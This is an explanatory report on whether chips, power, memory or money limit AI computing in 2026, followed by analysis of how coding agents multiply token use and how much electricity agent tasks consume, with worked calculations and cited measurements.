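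Another explanation for the old chips is that new ones are hard to install in older halls. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 system can draw up to 142 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Powered buildings are also getting more expensive. Digital Realty, one of the largest data-centre landlords, raised rents by 25.4% on renewed leases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 5.0% a quarter earlier. Customers are evidently paying a premium for both chips and places to run them.

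### Chips waiting for power

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August before their destinations were ready, and another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. Some of the racks went to warehouses. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) adds that some sites had floor space for more racks but no power for them, and that one team had no clear way to move incoming racks into data centres.

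This is strong evidence because Amazon's staff wrote the emails to move equipment and had no reason to persuade investors. But it doesn't establish that all the racks were idle. Amazon told Business Insider that storing finished hardware near its destination is good practice, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*.

The amount is small beside the whole industry. At New Carlisle's cost of $32 billion per gigawatt, which includes the buildings, $5 billion corresponds to a little over 0.15 GW. Even if Amazon had left the whole August delivery in warehouses, that would be well under 1% of the world's AI capacity. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI spending, estimates that $200–300 billion of chips are stored or without power across the industry. That would be about 6–9 GW at the same cost per gigawatt, or Nvidia's data-centre sales over two to three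 quarters. Some of this stock would be normal, because if buyers take three months to install chips, about a quarter's sales are always waiting. Zitron's total is therefore probably too high, though Epoch AI's estimates of sales are too imprecise to rule it out.

Chips can also be scarce while some sit idle. A company that fears a shortage takes delivery as soon as it can, even if its building is late, because it might otherwise lose its place in the queue. In *What are dark GPUs*, Singh (2026) attributes most of the idle stock to delays in getting electricity, but also mentions unfinished buildings and poor system design. Amazon has trouble finding electricians and plumbers in West Texas, and may have to build homes for the workers it brings in. Much of what companies call a power shortage is a shortage of finished buildings with electricity.

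### Executives and company filings

C.C. Wei of TSMC gave the most direct statement that chips are the limit. In January 2026 he told analysts that "still the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption", before adding "Not yet". According to the transcript (TSMC, 2026), cloud companies had told him that they began planning their power five or six years earlier, and asked him to solve the silicon shortage first. Customers who want more wafers have an incentive to tell TSMC that nothing else is missing. Wei's own interests are mixed, because admitting a shortage invites customers to try Samsung or Intel but also reassures investors who fear that his chips will end up in warehouses. By June he was telling reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck", as Wang reported.

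OpenAI buys or rents everything in the chain, so its executives have less reason to blame one input. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said the bottleneck was memory and had previously been power. Their statements fit the sequence well, though they describe only one company. Microsoft still called energy its main concern in late 2025, according to CNAS.

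People who sell power equipment or powered sites tend to name power as the limit. TeraWulf's chief executive has called access to power the defining constraint on AI infrastructure. Tu (2026), in *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*, reports that Ping Cheng, the chairman of the power-systems maker Delta Electronics, said on 29 October that shortages of electricity and of technicians trained in high-voltage direct current were slowing construction in the United States, which made delivery schedules harder to predict. Cheng's statement deserves more weight than TeraWulf's because unpredictable deliveries are awkward to admit to investors.

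Companies are more careful in filings than in speeches, because lawyers review filings and investors can sue over them. Thirty of the 42 companies that SEC-API.io surveyed reported some shortage, but only five did so in a formal filing. AMD, Dell and HPE, which build chips or servers, named memory. Nvidia wrote of "certain supply constraints", and its finance chief said that its growing purchase commitments were mainly for memory. Microsoft, the only one of the five that runs large data centres for its customers, added a paragraph on the availability of power.

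### Orders that companies do not place

Forecasts of a power shortage can hide a chip shortage. CNAS points out that a company expecting too little power won't try as hard to secure chips, so chipmakers see less demand and build less capacity. Suppose a company wants 500,000 accelerators in 2028 but expects power for only 300,000, so it orders 300,000. Its supplier can make 350,000, so it sees no shortage and adds no capacity. If the company then finds more power than it expected, it will be up to 150,000 accelerators short, and it will be too late to build a new fab.

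TSMC strengthens this feedback by checking its customers' sites. In October it had staff in the United States examining construction and electricity supply, and it allows for delays when it plans new fabs, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*. A late substation in 2026 could therefore mean fewer wafers in 2029. This protects TSMC from a glut, but it also means that the absence of a chip shortage is poor evidence that there would be enough chips if power arrived on time.

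Companies that expect chips to be scarce also distort the picture by ordering early and in quantity. Nvidia's binding commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026. Early orders make chips look scarcer now. If buildings are late, the chips pile up in warehouses, which makes power look scarcer too.

### Money

Money limits AI computing differently from a chip or a substation, because a company can spend it on whichever input is short. A fixed budget buys

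accelerators = budget ÷ full cost of each one

so a physical shortage that raises prices also makes a budget run out sooner. Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the increase on the price of memory. Much of the extra $20 billion therefore bought little extra computing.

The largest companies can still pay. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $18.2 billion to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026, but the company can borrow. Neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, are more exposed. According to SEC-API.io, they had $45–50 billion of available money against $165–175 billion of construction they had contracted to do, and only 21% of that capacity was running. CoreWeave's borrowing cost rose from 2.25 to 5.50 percentage points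 above the benchmark rate in five months. If a company borrowed the whole $32 billion cost of a gigawatt on those terms, the extra 3.25 points would cost it about:

$32 billion × 0.0325 ≈ $1.0 billion a year

That is nearly twice the gigawatt's electricity bill at $60 per megawatt-hour, so a lender's doubts can raise a neocloud's costs more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

Investors became more doubtful in autumn 2026. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October on worries about returns on AI spending, funding and interest rates, and by late that month the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius were among the companies whose shares had fallen most. Neocloud shares fell again after Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, disclosed that late neocloud projects had led the company to cut its capital spending forecast by $5 billion, as ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки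 со строительством ИИ ЦОД* reported in November. Falling share prices make it harder for a neocloud to raise money, and a late building brings in no rent to repay existing loans.

Even so, money does not yet seem to be the main limit for the industry. If it were, buyers would be cancelling orders and the wait for a new accelerator would be getting shorter. In November the wait for a B300 was still at least six months. Strong borrowers could still raise large sums. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. Financial pressure could spread if the smaller companies fail, because the larger ones have been relying on them for capacity.

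### Will power take over in 2027?

Altman reportedly expected power to become the limit again. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of the February broadcast on which he appeared, gives 2027 as the likely date. SEC-API.io's survey of company disclosures gives the same date. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 GW short of power through 2028, which is about 70% of the roughly 45 GW of AI capacity now running worldwide.

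News since October supports them. The bank Jefferies estimates that by mid-2026 developers had started building only half of the sites due to open that year. A large site takes about two years to build, so many of those opening dates were never realistic. Between 30% and 50% of the year's planned capacity may slip to 2027 or later because of power and other problems. Microsoft has reduced its contract with Nscale, a neocloud, after delays in getting electricity. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and that Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself if events beyond its control delay the project.

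Some of the larger figures are less useful because they include speculative projects. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, cites an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that the midterm elections put 191 GW of planned data centres at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than four times the AI capacity running worldwide, and developers would never have built most of it by 2028 anyway. Losing speculative projects matters far less than a six-month delay at a site whose chips have already arrived.

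The main evidence that chips are the limit comes from TSMC. On 15 October Wei said that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). TSMC says this is its own estimate of demand, after allowing for power supplies, construction and customers' finances. 박 reported that the company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, but ServerNews, citing The Register, reported that TSMC avoided a direct answer on that point. The 2027 forecast is therefore less firm than the statement about 2026. In April, Wei had said supply could meet demand in 2027, so his outlook has at least not improved.

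Worldwide, chips are more likely than power to be the tighter limit, because little new logic or memory capacity will open before late 2027 and accelerators can be sent wherever there is power. CNAS notes that American executives who call chips the tightest limit already assume they can build data centers in allied countries. It warns that if Washington restricted chip exports to those countries, the supply of buildings with power could become the limit again. Within the United States, power already limits some of the largest buyers and will probably limit more of them in 2027.

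If power becomes the main limit worldwide, chip prices should reflect it before official statistics do. Waiting times for accelerators would shorten and their prices would fall, while rents for buildings with a power supply kept rising. The cost of renting a B300 fell by 5.7% in the last week of November, but rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose that week.

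## How an agent turns one request into millions of tokens

Shortages of chips, memory and power depend on demand as well as supply, and one request to an AI agent can use more than a thousand times as many tokens as a question to a chatbot. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes a task. The best measurements of token use come from agents that write and repair software.

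### One coding task, step by step

A chatbot answers a question with a single call to the model. The user might type 200 tokens and the model might reply with 800, so the server handles about 1,000 tokens.

An agent calls the model many times to complete one request. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 31 rounds working on a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The model planned its approach in round 1, then read the project's test file and wrote a short program to reproduce the fault in round 10. It wrote a debugging script in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarised its repair in round 31.

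The model only writes text. To open a file or run a test, it writes a request, and a separate program called the harness carries it out on an ordinary computer. The harness adds the result to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses the next step. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes this cycle in several widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenHands.

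A model's context is everything it takes into account at one step, including the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, every file the agent has opened and the model's output so far. A chatbot also processes earlier messages again, but users rarely ask 31 questions in a row and paste in a source file with each one.

### Why the total grows so fast

Suppose a task starts with a context of c tokens, each step adds d tokens (the model's own text plus the tool's result), and the agent takes n steps. The first call reads c tokens, the second reads c + d, and the last reads c + (n − 1)d. Added up:

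tokens read = n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

For a starting context of 20,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens per step and 100 steps:

100 × 20,000 + 1,000 × 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 2,000,000 + 4,950,000 = 6.95 million

The last call reads 119,000 tokens, which is all the distinct text in the task. The model reads each of those tokens 58 times on average. The number of steps matters most:

| Change to the example | Tokens read |
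|---|---|
| None | 6.95 million |
| Starting context halved, to 10,000 | 5.95 million |
| New text per step doubled, to 2,000 | 11.9 million |
| Steps doubled, to 200 | 23.9 million |

If each step adds a steady amount of new text, the input grows quadratically, so doubling the length of a long task nearly quadruples the tokens. Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, which would be faster.

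Every model has a maximum context, so the context cannot keep growing throughout a long task. Many harnesses have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Suppose the harness in the example does this after step 50, when the context has reached 70,000 tokens, and replaces 50,000 of them with a 5,000-token summary. The next 50 steps start from 25,000 tokens, and the total for the task falls from 6.95 million to about 4.8 million. Part of that saving is lost if the summary leaves out a detail and the agent has to open a file again.

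If the harness summarises the context whenever it reaches a set size, the total number of tokens read grows in proportion to the number of steps. An agent that takes 1,000 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens still reads 100 million tokens.

### What cache reads save

Most of this reading repeats earlier work, and providers avoid much of the repetition by keeping the KV cache between calls. If the next call begins with the same text, the server loads the stored results and processes only what is new. Providers call this a cache read and charge much less for it than for fresh input.

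The table prices the 100-step example, assuming that the model writes 300 of the 1,000 new tokens in each step. The relative prices are assumptions close to what large providers charge, and a fresh input token costs 1:

| Type of token | Number | Relative price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 6,831,000 | 0.1 | 683,000 |
| New context, processed and stored | 119,000 | 1.25 | 149,000 |
| Text the model writes | 30,000 | 5 | 150,000 |
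| Total | | | 982,000 |

Without a cache the same task would cost 7.1 million, so caching cuts the cost by 86%. Cache reads account for 70% of the remaining cost. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases, from setting up to final checks, and found that cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in tokens and in dollars, although an output token costs dozens of times as much as a token read from the cache. The cost of cache reads rose steadily through the Astropy run, and individual rounds became expensive when the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a long script.

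*FlowPlan* points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens. The server skips most of the arithmetic for that text, but the stored results still take up memory and bandwidth.

The saving also depends on timing. Anthropic's storage price depends on how long the cache lasts, and Bai and colleagues used the five-minute price. If tests take ten minutes to run, a five-minute cache expires and the next call must process the whole context again. At step 60 of the example, that call would cost about 98,800 instead of 9,050, as much as eleven normal steps. Summarising has a smaller cost of the same kind, because the server has no stored results for the new summary.

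### What researchers have measured

Bai and colleagues ran eight models, all released in 2025, on 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public test set. Each model attempted each bug four times with the OpenHands harness, for 16,000 runs in total. The average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle solved in one reply.

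An agent's computing grows much less than its token count, because most of the extra tokens are cache reads. At the prices assumed above, the thousand-token chat costs 4,200, so the 100-step task uses 6,950 times as many tokens but costs about 230 times as much. Price is only a rough guide to computing, but the gap is wide enough that forecasters would overestimate an agent's computing if they multiplied a chatbot's by the ratio of tokens. OpenHands carried the full history forward without summarising it, which made the totals higher than some commercial agents would produce.

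Token use varied widely. Of the 500 bugs, the one that took the most tokens needed about 7 million more than the one that took the fewest, averaged over all the runs. When a model attempted the same bug four times, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed 30-fold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than OpenAI's GPT-5. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their forecasts were nearly always too low, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

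In *KAIROS*, Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati (2026) ran an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on a single Nvidia H100 and sent it a new coding task every 12.5 seconds on average. The chip served an average of 17 agents at a time. The agents took a mean of 37 turns, with runs ranging from one turn to 2,518. Many contexts peaked at tens of thousands of tokens, and a sizeable minority reached hundreds of thousands.

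With the same starting context and step size as the earlier example, 37 steps use 1.4 million tokens, about 1,400 times as many as a thousand-token chat. That is close to the ratio Bai and colleagues measured. The average doesn't show the long runs, which account for most of the total. A run of 2,518 turns cannot have added 1,000 tokens each time, because its context would have reached 2.5 million tokens. Even if it added only 100 tokens a turn, it would have read about 370 million in total.

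### Reasoning, retries and parallel agents

Recent models write out reasoning before they act, and users never see much of it. Providers charge for it as output, the most expensive type of token. If the harness keeps the reasoning in the context, the model also rereads it at every later step, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning at step 10 add 90,000 tokens of reading by step 100. Some harnesses discard old reasoning to avoid this, but the model may then have to work out the same thing again.

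Failed attempts stay in the context too. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared agents on problems of similar difficulty in different programming languages. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote code that would not compile and kept revising solutions that already passed the tests. Some first wrote a version in Python, which they were better at. The same problem could therefore take far more tokens in one language than in another, and the pattern was similar across models.

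Agents also tend to keep working on problems they cannot solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 bugs that every model fixed with 100 that none did. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the bugs it could not fix, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. When the researchers ranked each model's four attempts at a bug by cost, the second-cheapest succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but success then levelled off. In the more expensive attempts, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

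Some harnesses let an agent start sub-agents, each of which does part of the job in its own context. This can save tokens because no single context grows long. Five sub-agents that take 20 steps each read 2.95 million tokens in total, while one agent that takes 100 steps reads 6.95 million. In practice the saving may be smaller, because sub-agents may read the same files and the main agent must brief them and read their reports. But the sub-agents could take up to 36 steps each, or 180 in all, and still use fewer tokens than the single agent.

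Parallel agents raise consumption mainly by letting one person start much more work. By mid-October 2026, over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and more than 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. That is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users with very easy access to computing, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical customer's use.

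### Longer tasks

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

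Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for earlier models. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the estimate for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Released | Length of task, in human time |
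|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, according to Faisal. Recent estimates are much less precise than early ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which should make the estimates more precise. It also added open-ended work, at which the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains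 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These lengths measure how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. The gap can be larger on simpler work. In the *KAIROS* experiment, 17 agents ran at a time and a new one started every 12.5 seconds, which implies that the average agent finished in about three and a half minutes.

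The time a task would take a person is also a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional would need to fix each bug. Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation (0.32) between those estimates and token use. About 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

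Success in everyday work is also lower than METR's tasks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that extrapolations from METR's earlier results overstate these lengths 41-fold and 33-fold, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people new to the project, who take longer than a company's own experts.

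Computing demand depends on all the work that people give to agents, including the work that fails. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks of a certain length, they also use tokens on the other 54%. Longer time horizons raise demand mostly by leading people to delegate bigger jobs.

### What agents need from the hardware

An agent's context takes up space in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory for as long as the server keeps it there, even while a tool runs and the accelerator does no arithmetic for that agent. The server can delete the context and recompute it later, which repeats arithmetic already done. It can also copy the context to the cheaper memory attached to an ordinary processor and load it back when the tool finishes, but then the accelerator has to wait for the data.

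Few agents fit in one chip's memory. The H100 in the *KAIROS* experiment had 80 GB, and the model's weights took about 30 GB. If each token of context takes 0.1 MB, a plausible figure for a model of that size, the remaining 50 GB holds 500,000 tokens. That is enough for 500 chats of a thousand tokens each, but only four agents at the end of the 100-step example. A real server would run out of computing capacity before serving that many chats. The chip served 17 agents on average, which would have left room for about 29,000 tokens each.

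Yuan and colleagues also measured what happens when the contexts no longer fit in the chip's memory. They sent the chip copies of one 18-turn task, first at a rate it could handle and then 20% faster. At the faster rate, the server kept deleting contexts it would soon need again. It completed 44% fewer agents than at the slower rate, and each agent spent three times as long waiting for the model. When the server copied contexts to ordinary memory instead of deleting them, it still completed 42% fewer agents. A provider must therefore turn agents away, or make them queue, before the memory is full.

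Running a chip more slowly to save electricity can cause the same problem. Cutting the H100's speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz reduced its power by about 30% with little loss of performance. At lower speeds, tasks took longer while new ones kept arriving, so contexts piled up until they overflowed memory and the chip used more energy than before. The researchers' system slows the chip only when memory has spare room and holds back new agents when it does not. It cut average power by 27% while keeping even the slowest agents close to a target of 20 tokens a second.

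A 2026 survey by Chen, Yu and colleagues, *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference*, classes an agent's reasoning as limited by memory. Agents therefore add most to demand for high-bandwidth memory, which was already scarce.

Agents search projects, compile code and run tests on CPUs, and each agent needs its own protected workspace with some ordinary memory. Good measurements of this load are lacking. Yuan and colleagues state that the accelerators still use most of the power, but they did not measure the CPUs. Suppliers provide better evidence. TSMC credited agents with the revival in demand for CPUs, and Nvidia's Rubin racks have extra ordinary memory. Demand for these CPUs and memory adds to the shortages of 3-nanometre wafers and DRAM.

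## How much energy an agent task uses

A chatbot's answer takes about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, enough to run a 100-watt television for about 11 seconds. Estimates for a coding agent range from about 40 Wh for a short session to 600 Wh for a long one. The chat figure is much more reliable, because Google has measured it in its own data centres. No provider has published a similar measurement for agents, so the agent figures come from a few users' logs and from laboratory tests of fairly small models.

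### What a chat figure counts

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity behind Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. They took readings from the power supplies of the machines that served Gemini, added the data centres' overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

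| Part of the system | Wh | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| The servers' processors and ordinary memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines, kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

An energy figure's measurement boundary is the set of things it counts. Many studies count only the accelerators, and doing so across Google's whole fleet gives 0.14 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they also limited the count to the most efficient tenth of data centres, to imitate a benchmark on fully busy machines. The full figure still leaves out training, the wider internet and the user's own device.

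Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, reached a similar result without access to a provider's meters. They multiplied a server's power by the time it needs to write an answer, and spread the result over everyone it serves at once. For example, suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7,140 W, overhead adds 20%, and it writes 2,300 tokens per second for all its users together. A 300-token answer then uses:

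7,140 W × 1.2 × 300 ÷ 2,300 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.31 Wh

The median simulated answer from open models of more than 200 billion parameters used 0.31 Wh, and half the answers used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Answers with a median length of 5,000 tokens, typical of models that reason at length, used a median of 3.91 Wh.

The number of users sharing the server affects energy use per answer even more than the boundary does, because each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. Oviedo and colleagues compared published tests of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, adjusting for differences in number format. A test that ran one prompt at a time gave 1.01 Wh per answer, while two that imitated a busy service gave 0.04 and 0.05 Wh.

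Estimates of the energy used by chat agree well when they cover the same parts of the system and assume similar batching. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database of 134 published estimates, includes five for the standard models of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for a similar service, that range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh per query. One of the five comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who gave a figure of 0.34 Wh without a method.

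### From users' logs to watt-hours

Oviedo and colleagues left out tool calls and the handling of long contexts, where agents differ most from chatbots. Some of the missing data is available to users, because coding agents such as Claude Code record the number of tokens in every call to the model. Estimating electricity use from those counts requires the energy per token, which Anthropic does not publish.

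Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived it from prices. He began with an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4o uses 40 Wh to read 100,000 tokens and write about 530. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for fresh input, so he assumed that output also takes five times the energy:

40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million input tokens

That makes 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cache reads, so he put those at 39 Wh per million tokens. His median session had 24 calls and 592,439 tokens, and used 41 Wh. On a median working day, with two or three agents running at once, he used about 1,300 Wh, which he compared to running the dishwasher one more time.

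Couch calls his price assumption "pretty silly", since companies set prices for commercial reasons. The same method applied to a 10,000-token prompt gives about 200 Wh per million input tokens, half the figure he used. He chose the higher figure to be pessimistic. As a rough check, he scaled his energy use per dollar up to Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $10 billion. The result, 85 MW, is close to the minimum of 80 MW that an Epoch AI researcher suggested Anthropic uses for inference.

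Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, analysed his own, much heavier use in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). In eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion processed tokens. Of these tokens, 96% were cache reads, because an agent re-reads its context at every step, and about 0.4% were output. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in total, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60–290 Wh per prompt.

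Hausfather took that estimate from energy factors published by Watershed, a carbon-accounting company. Couch's factors give a similar total if all the remaining tokens count as fresh input:

| Tokens | Number | Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 million | 39 | 120 kWh |
| Other input | 115 million | 390 | 45 kWh |
| Output | 13 million | 1,950 | 25 kWh |
| Total | 3,200 million | | 190 kWh |

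The agreement is weaker support than it appears. Hausfather also tried a third set of factors, from a tool called claude-carbon, but the tool infers energy from prices, as Couch does, so an error in the link between price and energy would affect both.

Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, 15 times as much as Couch's. Nearly all of the gap comes from the amount of work, as Hausfather's sessions processed around ten million tokens, 17 times as many as Couch's, and included sub-agents for large data analyses. Hausfather's estimate is about 53 Wh per million tokens, and Couch's is about 69 Wh.

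### The energy of a cache read

Cache reads are so numerous that their assumed energy largely determines the total. Hausfather varied it from 1% to 25% of the energy of fresh input. With Couch's other factors held fixed, his eight weeks come out as follows:

| Energy of a cache read, relative to fresh input | Cache reads | Total | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 kWh | 82 kWh | 72 Wh |
| 5% | 60 kWh | 130 kWh | 114 Wh |
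| 10% | 120 kWh | 190 kWh | 167 Wh |
| 25% | 300 kWh | 370 kWh | 325 Wh |

Two experiments on open models support the values in the middle of the table. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), reusing stored results on the small model Qwen3-4B took 9 to 50 times less computing than processing the text afresh, or 2–11% as much, and the saving grew with the length of the context. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, measured electricity directly by reading the GPU's energy counter during each call a coding agent made, then used regression to divide the energy between types of token. A cache read took 4–8% as much energy as a fresh input token, depending on the model and chip. If a large commercial model behaves like these small ones, with cache reads taking 2–11% as much energy as fresh input, Hausfather's total would be about 95–200 kWh.

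The same measurements cast doubt on another of Couch's assumptions. Cho and colleagues found that an output token took 32 to 103 times as much energy as a fresh input token, not five times. Their figures for a 27-billion-parameter model divide Hausfather's energy very differently:

| | Share of energy, Couch's factors | Share of energy, Cho and colleagues' factors |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 63% | 11% |
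| Other input | 24% | 7% |
| Output | 13% | 82% |

The total would be only 15 kWh, but this covers a much smaller model and counts only the GPU's energy above its idle level, so it doesn't estimate what he used. The shares suggest that an agent could save more energy by writing less than by reading less. They probably overstate the difference for a commercial service, because Cho and colleagues attributed a GPU's energy to one call at a time, and batching calls saves much more energy on output than on input.

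Dividing the energy by type of token is also partly arbitrary, because an output token takes more energy when the chip has a longer stored context to fetch. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this, derived from the model's arithmetic and memory traffic and fitted to tests of 13 models on H100s. A typical prompt has grown from about 1,000 tokens in chat to 68,000 in agent work. By this formula, an agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one if the server reprocesses the whole prompt. Caching removes 93% of the energy used to read the prompt, but the request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Fetching the stored context accounts for 86% of the remaining energy.

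This gives a way to check Hausfather's total without using prices. His average call had a context of about 229,000 tokens, 3.4 times the 68,000 in the formula's example. If the fetching grows in proportion, a call takes about 14.5 times the energy of a chat answer, or 4.4 Wh. His 14,000 calls would then use about 60 kWh if each produced as much text as a chat answer. They produced about 900 tokens each, compared with 300–500 for a typical answer, which raises the figure to perhaps 110–180 kWh. That range includes his central estimate of 170 kWh, but the check is crude because Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted the formula partly to old models such as OPT, which cannot accept contexts nearly that long.

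### Coding tasks on a laboratory server

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, metered a whole server while an agent repaired software. The server had two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The agent worked through 50 bugs from the SWE-bench Verified test set, one at a time, and used an average of 2,989 kilojoules on each:

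2,989 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 830 Wh

The server drew about 1,400 W on average, so 830 Wh per bug corresponds to about 35 minutes of work. The GPUs used 56% of the electricity, the processors 24%, and fans, power conversion and other parts nearly all the rest. When the agent ran a test or a search, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 W to 150 W, but the processors stayed busy. Metering only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the energy. The 830 Wh excludes the building's cooling.

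That is more than five times Hausfather's estimate per prompt, although commercial models are probably much larger than 27 billion parameters. The main reason is that the agent had the server to itself. Luo and colleagues ran two other workloads on the same machine, which makes it possible to separate the causes:

| Workload | Energy per output token |
|---|---|
| Chat, 16 requests per second, batched | 0.92 joules |
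| Mathematics problems, one at a time | 29.8 joules |
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 58.4 joules |

The coding agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as batched chat. Running one request at a time explains a factor of 32, which was the increase for mathematics problems that used no tools and little context. The server drew about 1,400 W whether it generated 48 tokens per second for one request or 1,494 for many. The agent's growing context and the pauses while tools ran explain the remaining factor of two.

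A commercial provider runs many customers' calls together, so it avoids much of the 32-fold penalty. The agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per bug, which would take 13 Wh at the rate for batched chat, or 26 Wh after doubling for context and tools. A real service would probably need somewhat more, because long contexts reduce the number of users it can serve at once. So 830 Wh is a fair estimate for someone who runs an agent alone on such a server, but a large overestimate for a customer of a shared service running the same model.

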